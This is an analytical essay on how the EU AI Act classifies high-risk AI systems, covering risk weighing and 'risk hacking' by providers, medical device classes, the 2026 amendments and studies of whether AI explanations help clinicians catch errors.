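2. Weigh the reduction in risk that regulation would bring against its cost to providers, deployers and regulators. Legislators can then ban the system, impose requirements or leave it alone, and should choose the lowest class that keeps the balanced risk at an acceptable level.

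The Act weighs a system's purpose. For example, it generally bans emotion recognition at work but treats it as high-risk when it serves a medical or safety purpose, even though it may be just as intrusive.

Tool A, the invented hiring program, wrongly rejects 10,000 people a year. If the Act's requirements halved that number at the first-year cost estimated in 2021, each wrongful rejection avoided would cost €43 to €64, which seems worth paying. For a tool with the same error rate that screens only 1,000 applicants a year, the requirements would prevent five wrongful rejections, at €43,000 to €64,000 each. Someone weighing the costs for each system separately might well regulate only Tool A. The Act puts both tools in the same class because legislators weighed the costs once, for hiring tools in general.

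The framework explains the exceptions in the Act better than a simple calculation of expected harm would. But if a good purpose can move a system to a lower class while the possible harm stays the same, the class is closer to a judgement about how much regulation is worth having than to purely a measure of danger.

Gasiola and colleagues combine this framework with their severity-first reading of the Act. That reading suits the problem of units fairly well because it requires only a ranking of harms and a cut-off point. It is a better description of how legislators drew up the list than of what a provider does afterwards, because a provider gets no credit under the draft guidelines for showing that harm is unlikely.

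### Risk hacking

The Act leaves some assessments of risk to providers and deployers. Gasiola and colleagues say this could allow "risk hacking", the choice of whichever figure gives the lowest rating. For example, one of the Act's bans covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. Suppose a companionship app has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming a user in any one conversation. Its provider could cite that figure to call harm unlikely, even if the app holds ten million conversations a year and so seriously harms about 100 people.

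Their remedy is to require estimates under several definitions of probability, so the provider of the app would have to report both figures. They also mention using the top of the range of plausible probabilities, which would help when a company avoids looking for harm. If a provider tests 300 conversations and finds no harm, the simplest estimate of the probability is zero, but the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 1%. After 3,000 harmless conversations the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, so the company has a reason to keep testing.

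For listed systems, the draft guidelines leave less room for this kind of manipulation, because the exemptions depend on what a system does rather than on a calculated risk. A company that wants its system in a lower class has more to gain by wording the description to fit an exemption, for instance by calling a ranking tool "preparatory". Regulators can catch this only if they check the description against the product, which is probably easier than checking a probability.

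### The objection that the Act is not risk-based

Some critics think that the Act's categories are the wrong kind of thing altogether. According to Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the categories are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves. Gasiola and colleagues cite Tobias Mahler for the related point that the classes rest on an abstract assessment of risk by legislators. Criticisms like these suggest the following argument:

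1. A risk-based law should set a system's duties according to the risk that the system actually poses.
2. The AI Act sets them according to the field in which people use the system.
3. Therefore, the AI Act is not risk-based.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports the premise about fields, stating that an agent's high-risk status depends on its field of application and not on its architecture. But the premise is too crude as worded, because the list names particular uses within each field and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have little influence on decisions. A critic can easily fix this by replacing "field" with "kind of use". The revised premise is enough for the objection, because two programs that rank job applicants are both high-risk even if one makes ten times as many mistakes.

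Defenders of the list can reply to the premise that the law should go by actual risk by saying that the list is predictable. A company has to know its duties before it sells a product, when there may be no record of harm to estimate the risk from. This reply works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its provider can find it on the list in minutes. It works less well for the battery software, or for the 21 practitioners who struggled with the questionnaire. Final guidelines may help with unclear terms, but they can't supply facts about how a customer will use a product.

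Another reply to the same premise is that a list needs no contested numbers. If nobody can say how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death, a law that depended on the answer could never classify anything. This seems right about many harms to rights, but not about every harm. Levy and Perl point out that aviation authorities limit failures of critical functions, such as flight control, to one in a billion hours. They propose that regulators set a similar limit for AI systems and that statistical tests check whether each system meets it. Their tests measure how often small random changes to an input make a system give a wrong answer. That is useful for automatic braking, where everyone agrees what a wrong answer is. But a hiring program that consistently marks down older applicants could pass, because small changes to an application might not change its result.

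Regulators can also avoid precise probabilities by using a questionnaire instead of a fixed list. Canada's federal government scores each of its automated decision projects this way. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, which together place a system on one of four levels. Unlike the EU list, the questionnaire takes account of differences between systems with the same use. But someone still has to decide how many points each answer is worth, and the agencies that fill it in have an interest in a low score.

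Actual risk does matter under the Act once a system is classed as high-risk, because Article 9 requires the provider to assess and reduce it. This weakens the premise that duties depend only on the kind of use. But many of the duties are not about particular risks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Only 27 directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most of the others concerned processes and documents. These may still prevent harm, since a provider that keeps records can find its mistakes, but the count does show that much of the work is the same for careful and careless providers. Article 9 also doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk class, however dangerous they turn out to be.

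The objection is therefore right that the label doesn't measure how dangerous a particular system is. But legislators seem to have chosen the listed uses because they could do severe harm, so the objection is wrong if it means that risk played no part in the law.

The Commission can amend the list, so a mismatch between uses and risks need not last. If evidence showed that a listed use was harmless, the Commission could remove it. Adding a use is harder, because the list's eight areas are fixed and the Commission must compare the new use's risks with those of the uses already listed, which nobody has measured. Amending the list also would not distinguish a good hiring program from a bad one, because the Commission adds and removes uses, not individual products.

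## High risk as a product class: medical devices and safety components

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk through either the list in Annex III or Article 6(1), which borrows from product-safety law. Regulators were grading products by danger long before those products contained AI. They class a product by how badly it could hurt someone if it failed, and higher classes face stricter checks before sale. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that their wheelchairs meet the rules, but they must satisfy an outside body before they can sell pacemakers.

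### Device classes in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in 2021, sorts devices into four classes by their intended purpose and inherent risks. The risk levels in this table come from the European Commission's 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would revise the device rules.

| Class | Level of risk | Examples | Check before sale |
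|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Sticking plasters, wheelchairs | Normally the manufacturer's own |
| IIa | Low to medium | Hearing aids, most medical software | A notified body audits the quality system and examines a sample of technical files |
| IIb | Medium to high | Ventilators, infusion pumps | The same, with a larger sample |
| III | High | Heart valves, pacemakers | A notified body examines the file of every device, and for some an expert panel gives an opinion |

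A notified body is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has approved to check products. By the end of 2025 the EU had 51 of them for medical devices. There were far fewer when the regulation took effect, and the European Commission acknowledges that the shortage created bottlenecks. The step from class I to class IIa therefore matters a great deal to a small software company, because it then needs a notified body.

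A medical device's class reflects the harm a failure could cause, rather than how often the device fails. A pacemaker model that has never failed is still in class III because a failure could kill. Tests on blood and other samples have their own classes, A to D, which take account of the risk to public health as well as to the patient.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general rules on matters such as labelling and manufacturing, and companies can sell most of them without an FDA review. Class II devices must also meet requirements specific to their type, and the manufacturer usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III is for devices that support life or could cause serious harm, and manufacturers must give the FDA evidence that the devices are safe and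 effective.

A device unlike anything already on the US market also starts in class III, the highest class, even if it looks harmless, and stays there until the FDA agrees to move it to a lower one. A device may therefore be in class III because it is dangerous, or only because regulators have not seen one like it before.

### Grading software that gives advice

Most medical software can harm patients only indirectly, by misleading the person who acts on its output, so its risk grade has to depend on what that person might do. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a table for this purpose in 2014. The table grades software by the patient's condition (rows) and how much its output influences decisions about care (columns), with Category IV the highest risk.

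| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software drives care when it guides the next step, for instance by picking out patients who need a scan. It informs care when it only provides background information, such as a list of possible treatments.

This table has no axis for likelihood, unlike an ordinary risk matrix. A program that misreads one scan in ten is in the same category as one that misreads one in ten thousand, if they do the same job for the same patients. The columns resemble the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which also depend on how much a system influences a decision.

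Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation sets the risk class of medical software. As the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, explains, software is in class IIa by default if people use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs and a change in them could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

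The law firm Gleiss Lutz finds that virtually no software qualifies for class I under the current wording of Rule 11. A program that lists possible creams for mild eczema would be in the forum's lowest category, but Rule 11 puts it in class IIa.

Rule 11 also doesn't specify how likely the harm that a decision "may cause" must be. Almost any wrong diagnosis may cause a patient's death, so a strict reader could put most diagnostic software in class III. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the broad wording has often pushed software into class IIa or IIb.

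### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on these product rules. An AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a product that falls under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product. The listed laws deal with goods such as toys, lifts, cars and medical devices.
2. The law in question requires a third-party conformity assessment, one that an outside body carries out.

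Standalone medical software is usually a device itself, so it meets the first condition whether or not it is a safety component. Whether it meets the second depends on its class. Class IIa software must be assessed by a notified body, so if it uses AI, it is a high-risk AI system. Class I software normally doesn't need this assessment, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

A device in the "low to medium" class can therefore be a high-risk AI system. The device class reflects how much harm the product could do, while the high-risk label under Article 6(1) depends only on whether an outside check is compulsory. Recital 51 of the Act states that one label should not be inferred from the other. The Act also doesn't distinguish between the upper classes, so a program that grades acne and one that controls a ventilator are both "high-risk".

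Whether the law requires an outside check is less clear for some other products, such as toys. Under the EU's new toy rules, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid an outside assessment by a notified body by following official European standards. The European Commission's draft guidelines still treat such a toy as high-risk if it has an AI safety component, even if no notified body assesses it, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure doesn't affect the classification. In its July 2026 amendments, the EU confirmed that manufacturers keep this choice, provided they also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements.

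The amendments also excluded products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### A skin-lesion app and a wellness app

An app might photograph a mole, use AI to estimate how likely it is to be melanoma, and tell the user whether to see a doctor. The app is a medical device because its purpose is medical. Rule 11 puts it in class IIa at least, because people use its output to make decisions about diagnosis.

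The lesion app's class could well be higher than IIa, because a missed melanoma can kill. In the forum's table, the app is in category II if melanoma is a serious condition and the app only drives care, and in category IV if melanoma is critical and the app makes the diagnosis. Experts could disagree about the right class, but the app is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act either way, because every class from IIa upwards requires assessment by a notified body.

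The same company also sells a wellness app that uses the same camera and a similar neural network to score how smooth a user's skin looks and recommend a moisturiser. The company makes no medical claims for the app. It is not a medical device, and no other law in Annex I seems to cover it, so it does not meet the first condition. If the company began to advertise the app as a way to catch skin cancer early, its intended purpose would become medical, and it would very probably be high-risk even if its code stayed the same.

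These labels match the danger fairly well when people use each app only for its stated purpose, but less well when they don't. Suppose 1,000 people with early melanoma use each app. The lesion app catches 950 of the melanomas and misses 5%, wrongly reassuring 50 people. The wellness app gives most of its users a good score, and 10% of those with melanoma take this to mean that their mole is harmless and put off seeing a doctor. That is 100 people, twice as many as the lesion app misled.

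The figures are invented, and real users of a moisturiser app may be more sensible. Still, the device rules require the lesion app's manufacturer to look for harm after the product goes on sale. They place no such duty on the wellness app's maker, which might never find out if its app were misleading people.

### Safety components after the 2026 amendments

When AI is built into a larger product, the first condition usually depends on whether the AI is a safety component. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function, like a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone comes too close. It also qualifies if it has some other purpose but would endanger people or property if it failed.

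The European Commission's draft guidelines use household gas appliances to illustrate the second way. A system that adjusts combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. If a system only plans heating times around a family's habits, a fault would at worst leave them with a cold house or a higher bill, so it is not a safety component.

Manufacturers have more control over the test based on intended purpose, because they write that purpose themselves. They can't change the consequences of a failure by describing them differently.

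In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" because it was concerned that the old one extended the high-risk label too far. The old definition did not explain "safety function". Under the new one, a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

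Article 6(1b) narrows the exclusion, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. This would include the combustion system and another of the Commission's examples, a system that times the closing of lift doors. Its provider may intend it only to make the lift run efficiently, but a fault could injure a passenger.

Some systems that threaten only property may now be outside the definition. The general definition mentions property, but Article 6(1b) doesn't. Suppose an AI system improves the performance of pressure equipment in an unstaffed plant, and its failure could wreck the equipment without hurting anyone. Its provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that no other provision brings it back within the definition. A regulator could reply that a system able to wreck a plant was never "non-safety". The Commission's draft guidelines don't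 settle the point because they predate the amendments.

The new definition changes very little for stand-alone medical software, because the software is itself the product. The lesion app would be high-risk under either version.

### Machinery and the two sections of Annex I

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each product's own law.

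The July 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. A camera system that stops an industrial robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's own requirements for products begin to apply.

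EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising manufacturers' obligations, not removing them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until that text exists, a reader can infer little from a machine's high-risk label about the AI requirements its manufacturer will have to meet.

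### The proposal to revise the device rules

Medical devices are still in Section A. The Commission proposed moving them to Section B in December 2025, as part of its revision of the device rules. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted for the same move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents member state governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. According to the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, the Council's position prevailed when the two institutions agreed on the AI Act amendments in May.

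The debate has now moved to the revision of the device rules. By June, several governments supported limiting the AI Act for medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The Parliament's health committee approved its version on 3 December 2026. That version largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, reports that the Council adopted its own position on 8 December. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the current rules remain in force.

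The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11. In *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported on a talk by Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer. Alkhayat said the Commission wants to bring the rule closer to the forum's table and avoid placing software with little effect on patients in high classes. She added that turning a matrix into legal wording is "very complicated".

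Lawyers disagree about how the new wording would classify medical software. Gleiss Lutz concludes that it would generally be in class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) also expects more software to qualify for class I, with higher classes for software meant for "serious" or "critical" situations. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above, even in situations that are not serious. COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment, complains that terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

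Software's status under the AI Act depends on which reading is right. An app that grades acne is in class IIa today, which makes it a high-risk AI system. If Gleiss Lutz is right, the app would drop to class I, no longer need a notified body, and lose the high-risk label, even though neither the app nor the wording of Article 6(1) had changed. If *Solicitors Journal* is right, it would keep the label. The lesion app would probably keep it on either reading, because melanoma is a serious disease.

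If medical devices were moved to Section B, the lesion app would still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply to it directly.

### The dispute over double regulation

Manufacturers complain that the AI Act makes them prove the same things twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the device rules, its developer must already show that it works clinically, monitor it for problems after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check for patients. It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that use AI, saying that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

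Heavy regulation can also harm patients. The European Commission warns that overly burdensome requirements may lead manufacturers to withdraw devices or delay new ones. If a good cancer detector is delayed by a year, some patients will be diagnosed too late.

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, manufacturers follow the assessment procedure in the device rules, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it, so the complaint about a separate procedure is mostly wrong about the law. Manufacturers can also build the AI checks into their existing risk management and quality systems. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's duties because a product's own law already gives equal or better protection.

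Manufacturers would still have more to test and document, including the information that helps doctors interpret a system's output. Notified bodies would need staff who understand AI, and bodies already approved under the device rules must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If too few are designated, the bottlenecks could return.

Defenders of the Act reply that the extra work addresses risks that ordinary product law can miss. In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. It says the Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it.

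A check of overall performance could miss bias in the lesion app. Suppose the app misses 4% of melanomas on light skin and 20% on dark skin, and 95% of the melanomas in its clinical trial were on light skin. Its overall miss rate is then only 4.8%. Even under the device rules alone, a careful notified body might ask for separate figures by skin colour, since a missed cancer is a health harm for any patient. The AI Act adds a duty to check for bias, so finding the disparity depends less on how careful the notified body is.

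On the day of the health committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Neither the TÜV-Verband nor MedTech Europe is neutral, because testing companies earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

MedTech Europe also maintains that moving devices to Section B would not reduce oversight. This is plausible for machinery, because the Commission has a legal duty to carry over the relevant requirements by a fixed date. The proposal for devices seems less strict. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would update the device requirements "taking into account" the AI Act, which could mean copying most of its requirements or only a few. The Council of the EU notes that some governments want to add to the Commission's proposed powers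 to set AI requirements for devices. If the final law gives devices the same duty and deadline as machinery, manufacturers could have a single set of rules with little loss of protection for patients. If it doesn't, the lesion app could still be called high-risk, but its manufacturer might no longer have a specific duty to look for bias.

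## Why high-risk medical AI is asked to explain itself

Suppose a hospital dermatologist uses the lesion app, which estimates from a photograph how likely a mole is to be melanoma. The app puts one mole at 3%, but she thinks it looks dangerous. To decide whether to overrule the app, she would like to know how it arrived at that estimate. This is why many people want high-risk medical AI to be explainable. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn, in usable terms, why a system gave a particular output.

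### Readable models, added explanations and documentation

People who call for explainability may want any of three things. One is a model simple enough to read. A readable lesion app might give a mole one point each for asymmetry, a ragged border, several colours and a width over 6 millimetres, and refer the patient if the total reached three. The dermatologist could check the score and notice that the app had counted a smooth border as ragged.

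Most software that reads medical images uses neural networks, whose calculations are too large for anyone to follow, so developers often add an explanation after the fact. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. In 37 of them, the method scored parts of the image by importance. The most common of these methods, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly each region pushed the network towards its answer and shows the result as a heat map. Other methods look for a small edit to the image that would change the answer, or compare the image with typical examples. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

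Documentation describes the system as a whole, including its purpose, how its developer tested it, and how often it is wrong for different groups of patients. The dermatologist might learn from it that the app misses 20% of melanomas on dark skin, but not how the app assessed the mole in front of her.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act is mostly about documentation. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its purpose, its accuracy and the known risks. They must also describe features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't oblige a provider to replace a neural network with a readable model or add heat maps.

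Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting output but doesn't specify which to use. Both articles are due to apply to medical devices from August 2028, unless the EU first moves them to Section B of Annex I.

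According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Emergency triage software is on the list, so a patient whom it sends to the back of the queue may be entitled to an explanation from the hospital. The lesion app is high-risk only because it is a regulated product, so a patient whose melanoma it missed has no right to an explanation under Article 86, though she may have one under data protection law. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 matters only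 where data protection law doesn't already provide such a right.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, showing the basis for a recommendation can help to take software out of device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains them:

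1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

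The lesion app analyses photographs, so it fails the first criterion no matter how well its developer explains the app. Software that gives advice directly to patients is also a device.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion on independent review by describing the software's inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. The output should also show which patient information the software had and what was missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which details it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables mattered most. A program that matches kidney patients to treatments passes because it lists the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient fits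 their criteria.

The FDA doesn't accept software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as "time critical".

The EU requires high-risk systems to be transparent, whereas the US may exempt software from device rules partly because it is transparent. The American approach relies more on the doctor, since the FDA may never have reviewed the software. If doctors can't recognise bad advice even when they see its basis, the exemption replaces device rules with a check that doesn't work.

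### The argument for requiring explanations

As far as safety goes, the case for explanations is roughly this:

1. A wrong output from a high-risk medical system can do grave harm.
2. Clinicians must therefore be able to catch wrong outputs.
3. Explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs.
4. Therefore, the law should require explanations for high-risk medical systems.

A missed cancer is a grave harm, so it is reasonable to want clinicians to be able to catch errors, although overruling a good system can hurt patients too. According to a review cited in *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management*, low-risk screening can tolerate systems that are accurate but opaque, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. But a full justification protects patients from errors only if it changes what clinicians do when the system is wrong.

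Researchers can test whether explanations help clinicians catch a program's errors, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because it can rise while clinicians catch fewer errors. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor follows 80% of its good advice and 80% of its bad advice. She accepts 72 pieces of good advice and rejects two pieces of bad advice. If she is always wrong when she rejects good advice and always right when she rejects bad advice, she gets 74 cases right. Now suppose that adding explanations makes her more trusting, and she follows 90% of each. She gets 82 cases right but catches only one of the program's ten errors instead of two.

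### Heat maps and wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of this in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians from 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia and two other possible causes were. The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

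Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of lost accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up the loss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. This is misleading because accuracy fell further without explanations. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes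 the explanations' limited effect to the difficulty of understanding what they mean.

Other studies have found that explanations improve average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse with explanations. Ud Din and colleagues report better decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured them explicitly.

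Six studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two had good results, both using designs meant to counter over-reliance, such as contrasting explanations. Two others found harm, and in one of them clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In a separate trial in a working emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses at all. The evidence is also limited, since 33 of the 51 studies in the review involved ten clinicians or fewer and most had a high risk of bias.

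### Written reasoning and citations

Heat maps are hard to interpret, and explanations in plain English may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

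Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also seems to have made GPT-4 slightly more accurate, at 80% compared with 75%. In cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although it still showed an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning did look much safer than the list of five diagnoses, with which they followed such advice 80% of the time.

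Citations may influence doctors more strongly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then with CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

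The doctors also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The comparison covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the errors with convincing citations may have been the hardest to spot. The result is still a concern for the FDA's test, because these doctors could see the basis for CORA's advice and often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Whether or not CORA itself would qualify for the exemption, it works from text and shows its sources, much like the software that the test can exempt.

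Smaller studies are hardly more encouraging. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showed 28 physicians a model's ten suggested diagnoses and then its reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved, but when the model had missed the right disease, doctors' performance often failed to improve or got worse, even after they read the reasoning. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, compared four formats with 22 clinicians and found no significant difference in accuracy, although the clinicians trusted highlighted text most. The study had no group without explanations, so its result applies only to the choice of format.

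The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations improved their decisions, but mainly because they followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

Some evidence does favor explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall record of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But this combined score can rise just because clinicians accept more advice, as it did for the doctor who became more trusting. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A written explanation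 could therefore be a weak safeguard in a home version of the lesion app.

The general claim that explanations help clinicians catch errors is not well supported. It is more plausible for explanations designed to prompt doubt and tested on cases where the system is wrong. A law based on this narrower claim would require providers to show how clinicians behave when the system gives bad advice. Article 14 may already allow regulators to ask for this, since it requires effective oversight.

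### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, instead of black boxes with explanations added. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she reasoned, nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a doctor can't be sure whether her patient is in the other 10%.

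Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well.

This proposal could let inspectors find faults before a product goes on sale, an advantage that the trials don't measure. Suppose a lesion app learned to associate rulers with melanoma because doctors often photograph a ruler beside moles that worry them. If the model were readable, an inspector could see that it awards points for a ruler, without relying on a dermatologist to notice.

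Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images, because a list of pixels means nothing to a reader. She and her colleagues helped to develop ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned. But the errors of a model designed to be readable can still be hard to see. One of the ProtoPNet studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed found that the explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

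Her rule also doesn't settle what to do when the black box is more accurate. If the black box misses 5% of melanomas and the readable model misses 8%, choosing the readable one means missing 30 more of every 1,000 melanomas. To justify that choice, someone would have to show that readability prevents at least as much harm in other ways.

### Ghassemi and colleagues' case for validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show that a model relied on one corner of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there mattered, and may well assume it was the one she would have looked for. The three researchers recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from outside the group used to develop the model. They still think explanations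 are useful for finding faults during development and for auditing systems.

Medicine already accepts many treatments because they work, even when no one knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, likewise says that trust in AI should be based on performance, including results for groups that are often underrepresented in training data.

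Validation measures average performance, so the dermatologist can't tell from a 5% miss rate whether the app has missed a melanoma in the patient she is treating. A heat map may not show her either, and it could give her the false impression that it does. The app might help her more by reporting when its result is uncertain or when the photograph is unlike those in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists uncertainty, along with intended use, limitations and evidence, among the information clinicians need to decide whether to trust a system, verify its output or reject it.

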